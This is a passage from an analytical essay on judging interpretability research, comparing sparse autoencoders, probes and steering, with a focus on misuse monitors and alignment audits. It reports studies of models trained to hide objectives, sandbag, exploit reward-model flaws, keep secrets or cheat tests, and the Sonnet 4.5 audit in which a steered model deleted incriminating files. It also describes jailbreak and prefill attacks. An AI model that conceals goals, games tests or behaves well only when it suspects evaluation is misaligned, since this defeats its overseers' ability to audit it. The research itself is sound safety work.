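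The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) uses this result to explain why other researchers still report successes. Gallifant and colleagues, for example, found that autoencoder features beat ordinary probes on safety-related data, but those probes used only the last token. According to the survey, this is only part of the explanation, because the studies also differ in their features, classifiers and ways of combining tokens.

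Newer autoencoders have not changed the result much. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that clearly outperforms other autoencoders on one set of probing tests, but only marginally across the 113 datasets. That comparison includes only other autoencoders as baselines, so even a large gain would not show that the new design beats an ordinary probe. A marginal gain is also hard to interpret. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the measures in a standard test suite and found that the most reliable one, a probing test called sae-probes, still distinguishes poorly between variants of the same design.

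*SynthSAEBench* (2026) reproduces the gap between probes and autoencoders on artificial activations, where every true feature is known. Ordinary probes detected these features with an F1 score of 0.974, while the best autoencoder scored about 0.88. F1 combines precision with the share of positives caught. This result suggests that the gap is not just noise in tests on language models. However, the probes learned from correct labels for the true features, which nobody has for a real model.

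### Harmful requests in new disguises

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a narrower test in 2025 on a safety task, detecting harmful user requests. Some requests included a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick the model into complying. The researchers thought a sparse probe might rely on the concept of harm itself, while an ordinary probe might learn superficial signs of it.

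The training set contained 4,046 prompts for the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, such as an instruction to play a role. Other prompts only looked harmful, because they asked the model to count the words in a dangerous request. The 3,850 prompts in the shifted test came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

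Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the shifted test. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 features fit the training data and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on the shifted ones. The team suspected that its autoencoders had been trained on too little chat, so it trained them further on conversations, which closed only about half of the gap.

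The autoencoders did help in one way, by quickly revealing that the harmful and harmless datasets had different formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the comparison. Smith and colleagues note that this slightly favoured the ordinary probes, which might otherwise have learned the formatting. They also think they could have found the problem without autoencoders, given more time. In Kantamneni's study, an autoencoder feature and ordinary logistic regression both led to the discovery that the AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

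The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected to part of the conclusion. He argued that even if an autoencoder separated activations perfectly into concepts, a probe restricted to a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary one. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers work better when they depend on few concepts, which is not a claim about autoencoders. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the feature descriptions and exclude features that should be irrelevant. One of Smith's co-authors replied that autoencoders should be useful for tasks people care about if they are to be justified on practical grounds, and that he would have been happy with a close second. The size of the gap suggested to him that the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts.

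Marks is right that losing to a probe is weak evidence against a description. Smith and colleagues themselves list two incompatible explanations for the loss. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, or it may have one that the autoencoder missed. Their more direct evidence about the description comes from an ordinary probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. That probe also did worse on the shifted test, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information about harmful intent. The practical claim is simpler to judge, and Marks's objection is not a reason for a developer to use the sparse probe.

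### Steering and its side effects

A steering method has to produce the intended change without damaging the model's other behaviour. Adding a large enough multiple of a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction to a model's activations will make it mention the bridge in every answer, even when the question is unrelated. The intended change can also be hard to separate from a side effect, as with the vector used to suppress evaluation awareness, which might itself have introduced bad behaviour.

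Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a benchmark that takes this into account. They chose 500 concepts for each of four layers in two versions of Gemma 2, using published descriptions of autoencoder features. To test steering, they gave the model ordinary instructions and tried to make it include the concept in its responses. A language model judged each response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

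score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A fluent response about the bridge that ignores the user's question gets 2 for the concept, 0 for following the instruction and 2 for fluency. The ordinary average of these scores is 1.33, but their harmonic mean is 0. With every method, stronger steering makes the model worse at following instructions, so Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each concept on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

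They also tested whether each method could detect the concepts in text. The table gives averages over the four layers for some of the methods:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method that learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
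| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature with the published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

Success at detection did not carry over to steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst steering methods. Choosing autoencoder features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but slightly harmed steering. A team that wants to claim a direction is useful for both detection and steering therefore has to test it on both.

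The labelled examples also make the comparison fairer. The linear probe and the difference in averages learned from 144 examples per concept, while the ordinary autoencoder method relied on a published description that might be wrong. When Wu and colleagues used the same examples to choose the autoencoder feature, most of the gap in detection disappeared, but the gap in steering remained. Incorrect feature descriptions therefore probably explain more of the failure at detection than at steering.

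The detection results warrant some caution because counting words did almost as well as reading activations. One language model wrote the positive examples and another wrote most of the negative ones, so word counts could pick up differences in style as well as the concept. Anyone who claims that detection requires access to a model's internals should include a baseline as simple as word counts.

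Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, think AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders. They labelled features by matching them with users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the best matches. Steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting.

This is a partial rebuttal, as they say. Steering with autoencoder features can work much better than the AxBench average suggests, but they took their LoRA scores from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on a sample of the old descriptions, possibly because the tags are simpler, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too. A like-for-like comparison would run every method on the same tags. They also selected the features that seemed most suitable, so their result supports a claim about concepts for which a good feature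 exists, but not about every concept a user might want.

Prompting is a fair baseline for a tool claim, because a user who wants a poem about baseball does not care why prompting works. Jørgensen and Hansen remark that it can seem unfair because developers train chat models to follow instructions, but they accept that it matters for practical use. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and see more value in it for research, where it can confirm that a feature has the effect its label suggests. When they looked only at whether the concept appeared in the response, their features did almost as well as prompting, which is causal evidence for the labels.

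### Probes that watch for misuse

The best evidence that activations are useful in practice comes from ordinary probes. Training models to refuse to help with cyberattacks or weapons is not reliable enough, so AI companies also use classifiers to monitor conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a monitoring system that uses separate language models and added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. A probe could cost far less because it uses activations the chatbot has already computed.

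In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared the probes with language models that read the same prompts and answered whether they were harmful. Their combined error score weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all users are harmless.

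| | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | Selected probe | Simple linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Missed attacks, very long prompts | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Missed attacks, conversations that gradually become malicious | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
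| Missed attacks, known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% | 70.5% |
| Missed attacks, requests rewritten as stories | 20.7% | 42.5% | 47.6% |
| Combined error | 2.04% | 2.64% | 6.18% |

The simple probe averages its readings over the whole prompt. In a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens, a short malicious request hardly changes that average, so the probe misses nearly all such requests. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. This let it work on long prompts after training only on short ones, and training on long prompts cost 22 times as much.

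The selected probe has a somewhat higher combined error than Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It beats a cheaper language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which had an error of 3.71%. Kramár and colleagues write at one point that another of their probes outperforms all the language models, but in their results its error is 2.50%, higher than those of Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

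The best results came from using both methods. In a cascade, the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. The cost per prompt is roughly

cost of probe + share passed on × cost of language model

Passing about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, and even a cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash had a lower error than Flash. But the error bars are wide and most of the results overlap, so the cost saving is much better established than the exact ranking.

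Under the rules for fair comparisons, the probes had an unfair advantage in tuning. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe 100 times with different random starting points and kept the best performer on validation data, and an automated search tried about 2,500 further designs. They used one fixed prompt for the language models, though they tried eight others and found no significant improvement. This advantage would weaken a claim that probes are more accurate than language models, but it hardly affects a claim about a ten-thousandfold difference in cost.

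Drawing on these findings, Google has since deployed misuse probes in Gemini, which shows that the company found them worth using. But the error rates come from prepared datasets, and real attackers will adapt. The new designs did not greatly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

In preliminary experiments, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that activation probes did better than three commercial language models and some smaller models designed for safety monitoring. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that adding a probe to a separate classifier improved robustness more than adding a second classifier did.

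Whether any of this counts as a success for interpretability is debatable. Marks argues that a probe is a non-interpretability baseline if people use it only as a classifier and never study its direction. The Gemini probes from Kramár and colleagues can work without anyone knowing whether the model has a concept of a cyberattack. Whether a probe counts as interpretability makes no difference to a developer choosing a monitor. It matters only when someone cites the success of probes as evidence for more ambitious interpretability methods, such as sparse autoencoders, which performed worse than probes in the comparisons above.

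### Other ways to be useful

A less accurate method may still be worth using, but its supporters must then make and test a narrower claim.

One such claim is that the direction improves detection when combined with other methods. In the invented example, the direction caught ten made-up answers that asking for confidence missed. Software that warned the user whenever either method raised an alarm would catch 76, but it could raise up to 90 false alarms. A fair comparison would adjust the thresholds until the combination raised 45 false alarms, the same number as asking alone. Suppose it then caught 73 made-up answers, compared with 66 for asking alone. Adding the direction would have helped, but asking combined with the linear probe might catch 79. To justify including the direction, the team would have to show that adding it to the best combination available without it increases the number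 caught.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compared a probe combined with a classifier against two classifiers combined. This is a better test than comparing against one classifier, because adding any second detector might help. The paper also found that the probe's scores agreed less with a classifier's than the two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. This explains why adding the probe helped more than adding a second classifier, since a detector that makes the same mistakes as the existing one adds little, however accurate it is.

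A claim that a method saves compute needs a comparison with alternatives at the same accuracy, or a comparison of accuracy at the same compute. The alternatives should include simple ones, such as a small language model or a word count, because these may also use less compute than the most demanding option. The total compute should include preparation. Reading a single autoencoder feature takes little compute, but somebody first has to train the autoencoder, and Smith's team also had to train it further on chat to detect harmful intent. A company that monitors billions of prompts can spread this preparation over far more uses than a researcher with one dataset.

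Sparse autoencoders might also be useful because they learn features without labels, whereas a probe needs examples of what it should detect. Testing this claim requires comparing them with other methods that need no labels, such as prompting or clustering, and counting any labels used along the way. Jørgensen and Hansen's method would not count as label-free, because it uses Stack Exchange tags to choose the features. The advantage is also small where labels are cheap. In AxBench, a language model generated examples for less than $0.00006 each, so 144 of them cost less than a cent.

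Marks is considering a harder case, where nobody can collect data that isolates the unwanted behaviour. For instance, it might be impossible to find examples that distinguish a model saying what it believes from it saying what it thinks people believe. In earlier work, he and his colleagues removed the influence of gender from a classifier of people's professions by reading descriptions of features and deleting the relevant ones, without labelled examples of gender. Marks still thinks the argument is sound, but he acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise in practice if people put as much effort into making data as they now put into interpretability. To settle this, someone would have to find a realistic task of this kind, give one team the features and another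 the same amount of time to create labels, and compare the results. The invented team could not rely on this argument, because it used labels for recognised and unrecognised people to find its direction, while asking the model for its confidence needs labels only to set the threshold.

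## How can an auditing tool be shown to help an auditor?

Researchers can score a detector of made-up answers on its own because they already know which answers are made up. Auditing is harder to score because the auditor does not know what, if anything, is wrong with the model. A tool might list the features that are active while a model describes its goals, but the auditor still has to notice the important ones, guess what they mean and test the guess. Accurate output does not help if the auditor ignores it, and partly accurate output can mislead the auditor.

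The outcome to measure is therefore what the auditor finds. The basic experiment gives the same auditor, or equally good ones, a set of models whose hidden behaviour the experimenters know and the auditor does not:

uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

Suppose the team in the invented example offers its recognition direction to auditors looking for models that pretend not to know someone. The team trains 20 models, each of which denies knowing a different public figure. Auditors who can only chat with the models identify the person in 8 cases, and auditors who also see the direction's readings do so in 13, an uplift of 25 percentage points. The usual rules for fair baselines apply, and both groups also need the same amount of time and number of guesses.

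### Blinded teams

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have some behaviour. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the best-known blinded game, in which the model organism was Anthropic's variant of Claude with a concealed goal. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on documents about supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that grade a chatbot's answers during training. One such flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it began to exploit others that appeared only in the documents. In effect, its objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly. They also trained it not to reveal this objective.

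Four teams who knew nothing about the objective investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and did not find it.

This shows that people can uncover a concealed objective if they have enough access. Sparse autoencoders were among the techniques that the successful teams used, but the result does not show how much they contributed, because no team had everything except the autoencoders. The fourth team lacked the training data as well as the activations. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind points out that a small part of the data was obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. Four teams is also a very small sample. If access made no difference and one of the four teams failed by chance, there would be a one in four chance that the fourth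 team was the one that failed.

The experimenters cannot rerun the game with the same people, who now know the answer. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, which used models that deliberately underperformed on tests. They had ten models and one team of auditors, so they could not estimate a detection rate or judge each method's chances independently. Several methods, including sparse autoencoders, looked promising when the researchers tried them after the game. But the researchers knew by then which models were underperforming, and they accept that the results are not strong evidence that the methods would have helped the blinded team.

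AI agents can replay a game as often as researchers like. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the Marks game 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The agents had no new interpretability tool, so an experimenter who gives one group of agents more attempts than another could easily mistake the effect of the extra attempts for the effect of a tool.

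### Models that keep secrets

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared many methods on three kinds of model organism in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another follows a Base64-encoded instruction hidden in its prompt. The third gives advice that assumes the user is a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender. The auditor is a smaller language model that sees one prompt and response and guesses the secret. The researchers measured how much the auditor's guesses improve when it also sees a tool's output.

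The white-box tools, which use the model's activations, included sparse autoencoders and the logit lens. The logit lens takes activations from an earlier layer and applies the model's final step, which turns them into scores for possible next tokens. It can reveal words that score highly at that layer but that the model does not output. On ordinary questions, both tools significantly improved the auditor's guesses in most settings.

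Cywiński's team also ran a control in which the auditor received the same kind of output from the original model, which had no secret. This output didn't help the auditor and sometimes misled it, except in the Base64 setting, where the original model could already decode some of the instructions. The control makes it unlikely that the tool helped merely by giving the auditor more text to read. An auditing experiment can need such a control as well as a task baseline, to test whether the tool's output contains any information about the model under investigation.

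When the auditor asked for the secret directly, black-box methods, which use only the model's inputs and outputs, did better than white-box tools. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. Prefill-based attacks succeeded over 90% of the time in the Base64 and gender settings. White-box tools did worse partly because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations may contain little trace of it. No method worked well on direct questions about the secret word.

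The auditor had only one response to work with in each trial. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a longer conversation might uncover the same secrets without the tools, which makes it hard to show that anyone needs them.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests and invented citations. They planted each behaviour by training either on example conversations or on documents describing it, then used one of two kinds of further training to stop the models from confessing. This gave 56 models.

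The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could always chat with the model it was auditing. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool, or 896 times per tool.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
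| Prefilling, or similar black-box methods, with the agent writing the inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with another model writing many inputs | 51.6% |
| Getting the model to write the user's messages, with another model writing many inputs | 53.2% |
| Getting the model to continue raw text, with another model writing many inputs | 58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
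| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best results came from black-box methods with extra help, which included up to 100 responses from the model at a time. The comparison therefore does not show whether the gain came from better ideas for inputs or just from seeing more of the model's behaviour. This distinction may not matter to a user choosing a tool, but it would matter to a researcher trying to explain the gain.

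Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model. The five white-box tools together raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, which also penalised confessions, the tools reduced success by an average of 3.5 points on the document-trained models and 3.8 points on those trained on conversations. A benchmark with only the easiest type of model would have made the white-box tools look generally useful.

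One of the individual successes involved a model that expressed scepticism about regulating AI whenever somebody mentioned specific legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders, whose features about regulation prompted it to ask the right questions. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, and in 15 with two of the assisted black-box methods. The researchers had also used this model, along with 11 others, while developing their tools, so it was a favourable case.

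Sheshadri and colleagues found what they call a tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool produces good evidence but the agent does no better with it. They give several reasons:

- The agent often failed to use a tool. In two thirds of the runs where it could have asked the model to continue raw text, it never did. For behaviours that the assisted version reliably revealed in document-trained models, the agent succeeded only about 15% of the time when it had to write the inputs itself.
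- Some tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent investigated those. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them.
- Evidence did not always lead to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only passed the tests. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and code.

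A researcher who already knows the answer can easily see that programming features are relevant to the cheating model, so a tool's accuracy in a demonstration can greatly overstate its value in an audit. The gap between the two also depends on the auditor. The results do not show that the tools would be useless to everyone, because a more capable agent, or a person experienced with sparse autoencoders, might have followed up the clue.

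The success rates also cannot measure how often a tool would lead an auditor to accuse a harmless model, because every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour and the agent is not penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. Honesty steering seems especially likely to lead to such false accusations.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 against evaluation awareness as part of a real audit before the model's release. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in 100 invented scenarios that gave it an opportunity to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. But in over 80% of them it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

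Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 14 vectors that the researchers thought might represent this awareness. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between the activations for two contrasting prompts, such as one that introduced a fictional scenario and one that introduced a real one. The researchers subtracted one vector at a time from the activations at every token. For all 14, this significantly reduced how often the model mentioned being tested. The rate of misaligned actions rose to 8–9% with the most effective vectors, but with most it was 1–5% or stayed at zero.

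The familiar figure of roughly 8% is therefore a maximum. With 100 scenarios, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so the smallest increases may be noise, though an increase to 8% is very unlikely to be noise.

The main control was to subtract ten random autoencoder features. These reduced the model's remarks about testing by less and caused no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that a strong push in an arbitrary direction was not enough to make Sonnet 4.5 misbehave. The random features had the same length as the other autoencoder features, but the researchers scaled the contrasting-prompt vectors differently, so the control is less suitable for those. It would have helped to subtract other contrasting-prompt vectors of the same length, made from prompts unrelated to testing.

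Random features also cannot rule out Google DeepMind's concern that a vector may contain concepts related to misalignment as well as awareness of testing. Anthropic could not exclude this confound, but considered it less likely because the contrasting prompts do not mention good or bad behaviour and the features do not appear to concern ethics. The steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which is unusual when an unsteered model misbehaves in these scenarios. The researchers chose the steering strengths by trial and error and excluded garbled responses, but coherent responses can still show poorer judgement.

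Further experiments gave mixed results. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, subtracting the vectors led to misaligned actions in one or a few cases. In scenarios about financial crime, it led to none. In longer conversations with an automated auditor, the strongest vectors increased concerning behaviour much more than random features did. In an earlier version of the model, studied without steering, the activity of four of the features predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance when the model did not mention being tested. This suggests that the features have a small influence on ordinary behaviour.

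The audit supports the claim that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in some tests partly because it recognised them. It does not show that the model would misbehave 8% of the time in real use, because people do not use the steered model and the scenarios were invented. The true rate could be lower if steering caused some of the misconduct, or higher if the steered model still treated the scenarios as possible tests. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the original scenarios without steering, so Sonnet 4.5 did better on this measure even when steered.

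The case is incomplete as evidence for a tool. Anyone reading the responses could see that the model suspected a test. Steering added evidence that the suspicion affected its behaviour, which the auditors could not have learned from the 0% result alone. But no second team tested this without using activations, for example by making the scenarios more realistic, and there was no planted answer to check the conclusion against.

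In a related project, Tim Hua and colleagues trained models to behave differently when tested, so they knew what steering should reveal. Hua reports in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that steering made the models behave as they would in real use. This makes the method more credible, at least for models deliberately trained to behave this way. Hua also reports that when Anthropic repeated the steering on the later Claude Opus 4.5, the model mentioned testing less often, but its rate of misaligned behaviour hardly changed. Hua guesses that its training had made it rely less on thoughts about being tested. Steering may instead have removed the remarks but left some of the awareness behind, and the audit alone cannot show which explanation is right.

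Nanda's team says that sparse autoencoders did not beat steering in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, despite all the work the field had put into them. The team presumably means steering with contrasting-prompt vectors, because Anthropic also steered with autoencoder features. The team had expected autoencoders to make it easier to steer against an abstract concept like the one in this audit. The audit did not compare the two methods fairly, since the researchers scaled the two kinds of vector differently. But a contrasting-prompt vector needs only two short prompts, so an autoencoder would have to do clearly better to justify training one for this task. The audit also used autoencoders for discovery, by looking for features that had become more active on these tests during training. The steering results don't measure how valuable that was.

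### Planted and natural behaviour

Auditors of real models look for behaviour that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model's representations, which might make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.

This has already distorted some results. For an earlier draft, Cywiński's team trained its secret-word and gender models without any unrelated conversations. The secret-word models' activations became biased towards the secret everywhere, which made the white-box tools look unrealistically effective on those models. The team then added ten times as many unrelated examples as secret ones.

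The way a test model was trained can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 models from an existing collection that made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. The original training had damaged the models' ability to hold a normal conversation and made their written reasoning easy to distinguish from the original model's. The researchers retrained them with the same rules by a different method. An agent using the logit lens improved most at working out the rule where general abilities recovered most. In another collection, of 19 small models, the logit lens did better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). These are correlations, and the second comes from only 19 models, but they suggest that a damaged model is a poor test of a tool. Wang,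 Bau and Wallace recommend checking that a model organism shows the planted behaviour, keeps its original abilities and has no obvious traces of training in its text or activations.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd responses to mostly real user prompts instead of planting behaviours. They then edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, the model Gemma 3 27B was wrong about what a short function called `randomNum` would return. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. A separate AI agent then read the original conversation and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Sometimes the agent could also use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations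 in words.

None of the tools improved the agent's predictions on either of the two main models. The result held with agents from three companies, and after an AI system had spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings. It is more convincing because Karvonen was the lead author of the work that introduced activation oracles. The tools did change the agent's answers, but they misled it or missed the relevant information often enough to offset the cases in which they helped. Their outputs usually included both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output contained an explicit statement of the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

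The tools' success on planted behaviours and failure on natural ones could be due to the kind of behaviour or to differences between the tasks. The agent in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment could already see the behaviour and had a possible cause to judge, whereas an auditor has to discover both, often in a model that conceals them. The experiment also excluded steering and activation patching, because an agent that could intervene might have run the test it was supposed to predict. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to give the same prediction task to models with planted behaviours.

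### Evidence that a tool helps auditors

For the recognition direction, a convincing study might use 40 models that each deny knowing somebody, trained in several ways, and ten ordinary models that conceal nobody. Auditors would have equal time, and the experimenters would compare several sets of tools. The results might be as follows:

| What the auditors have | Person identified (40 models) | False accusation (10 ordinary models) |
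|---|---|---|
| Chat | 14 | 1 |
| Chat and readings taken from an unrelated model | 13 | 2 |
| Chat and the real readings | 22 | 2 |
| Chat and prefilling | 27 | 1 |
| Chat, prefilling and the real readings | 28 | 3 |

The real readings contain useful information, since readings from an unrelated model did not help. They also help auditors who can only chat. But an auditor who can read a model's activations can usually also choose how its answers begin, so few would have the readings without prefilling. For auditors with both, the readings add one success in 40 and two false accusations in ten, and either difference could be due to chance. The team could say that its direction reveals some concealed knowledge, but not that it helps auditors who already use prefilling.

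If the readings had instead raised the last row to 36, the team would still need to check that the gain was not confined to one training method. Running the auditors hundreds of times on the same few models would only measure the effect on those models more precisely. The team would also have to say who the auditors were, since an agent may ignore a clue that an experienced person would follow.

Such a result would still concern planted denials. To support a claim about real audits, the team could give auditors released models that unexpectedly decline to discuss certain people. Nobody would know the right explanation beforehand, but auditors with and without the readings could predict which prompt changes would make each model answer. The team could then try those changes.

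## How should a paper that makes both kinds of claim be judged?

Suppose the team in the invented example tests the recognition direction by swapping readings between celebrities with unusual names and unknown John Smiths. The results are those expected if the direction encodes recognition rather than rare spelling, and the effect holds when the questions are reworded. But at 45 false alarms, the warning software catches 61 of 100 made-up answers, while a linear probe catches 72. The paper claims both that the direction encodes recognition and that it is the best way to flag made-up answers, and a reviewer has to decide what to accept.

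### Three rules a reviewer could follow

The quickest rule is to classify the whole paper by its main contribution and apply the matching standard. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind similarly asks what a project's key output is. This works if the other claim is only a passing remark, but here the verdict would depend entirely on the classification. A reviewer who thinks the paper is mainly about how the model works would accept all of it, even though the team's own results contradict its claim about the warning. A reviewer who thinks it is mainly about a detector would reject all of it, even though its description of the model is well supported.

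A stricter reviewer could apply both standards to every claim, requiring causal tests and better performance than simpler methods. Few weak claims would pass, and someone who funds research only for its practical value might want this. But the probe's better score doesn't show whether the direction encodes recognition. The rule would also reject the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, because completing a sentence about Mary and John doesn't require finding a circuit. It would reject Google's misuse probes for Gemini too, which work without anyone knowing what concept they detect.

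The remaining option is to judge each claim separately. The reviewer would accept the description for the model and names the team tested, but ask the team to withdraw the claim that the direction is the best detector.

| Rule | The direction encodes recognition, and the probe beats the warning | The direction tracks rare spellings, and the warning beats the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Main contribution, classified as a description | Accepts both claims | Rejects both |
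| Main contribution, classified as a tool | Rejects both | Accepts both |
| Both standards for every claim | Rejects both | Rejects both |
| Each claim separately | Accepts only the description | Accepts only the warning |

Only the last row fits the evidence in both cases. But judging claims separately takes longer, and it does not account for how much each claim matters, so a paper could look fairly good if nine trivial claims were true and its one important claim was false.

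A reviewer who checks both claims can also miss a third that connects them. Suppose the team writes that the warning will work in French because the direction encodes recognition. This could be wrong even if the direction does encode recognition and the warning works in English, for example if the model represents recognition differently when the input is in French. A reviewer has to treat that "because" as a further claim that needs its own evidence. In the best-known mixed paper in the field, the connecting claim turned out to be the weak one.

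### ROME and the location of facts

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues asked where a language model stores a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens of "The Space Needle", so that "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
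3. During the noisy run, restore the recorded activations at one layer and one token, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

Restoring the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name had a large effect. The researchers attributed this mainly to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and concluded that these layers store the association. They then introduced ROME, which changes the weights of one such layer so that the model gives a new answer, such as Paris. They compared ROME with fine-tuning and other editing methods, and checked whether an edit still worked when they rephrased the question and whether it left similar facts unchanged.

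The paper therefore had causal evidence for its description and task baselines for its tool. It also suggested that the description explained where to use the tool. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) by comparing how strongly tracing implicated each layer with how well an edit to that layer worked. They found almost no relation, and edits often succeeded in layers where tracing found little sign of the fact. They also tried versions of the editing task that more closely resembled tracing. One showed some relation, but which layer they had edited still predicted success far better than the tracing results did.

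This result refutes the claim that tracing finds the best layer to edit. It also removes one argument for the description, because successful editing is poor evidence that a layer stores a fact if editing other layers works too. It does not refute the tracing experiments, since an edit to a later layer might replace the answer on its way to the output and leave the stored fact where it was. Nor does it change how ROME compares with the editing methods it beat.

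A reviewer in 2022 who treated this as a tool paper would have seen good comparisons and had no reason to ask how its two claims were connected. Requiring both standards would not have helped, because the paper offered evidence of both kinds. It lacked an experiment that edited layers tracing did not favour and compared the outcome with the tracing results for each fact.

Later work has kept the editing method and gives mixed evidence on whether good descriptions make better tools. Orgad and colleagues list ROME among their examples of precise, tested actions that came from interpretability, though they call targeted changes to a model "not yet fully practical". They trace ROME to the 2021 account of feed-forward layers as a kind of memory, which does not depend on causal tracing. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) cites one finding that a feature's interpretability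 only weakly indicates how useful it is for steering, and others that editing single-concept features does less collateral damage. A good description may therefore help limit side effects even if it does little to strengthen the intervention.

### The entity-recognition study

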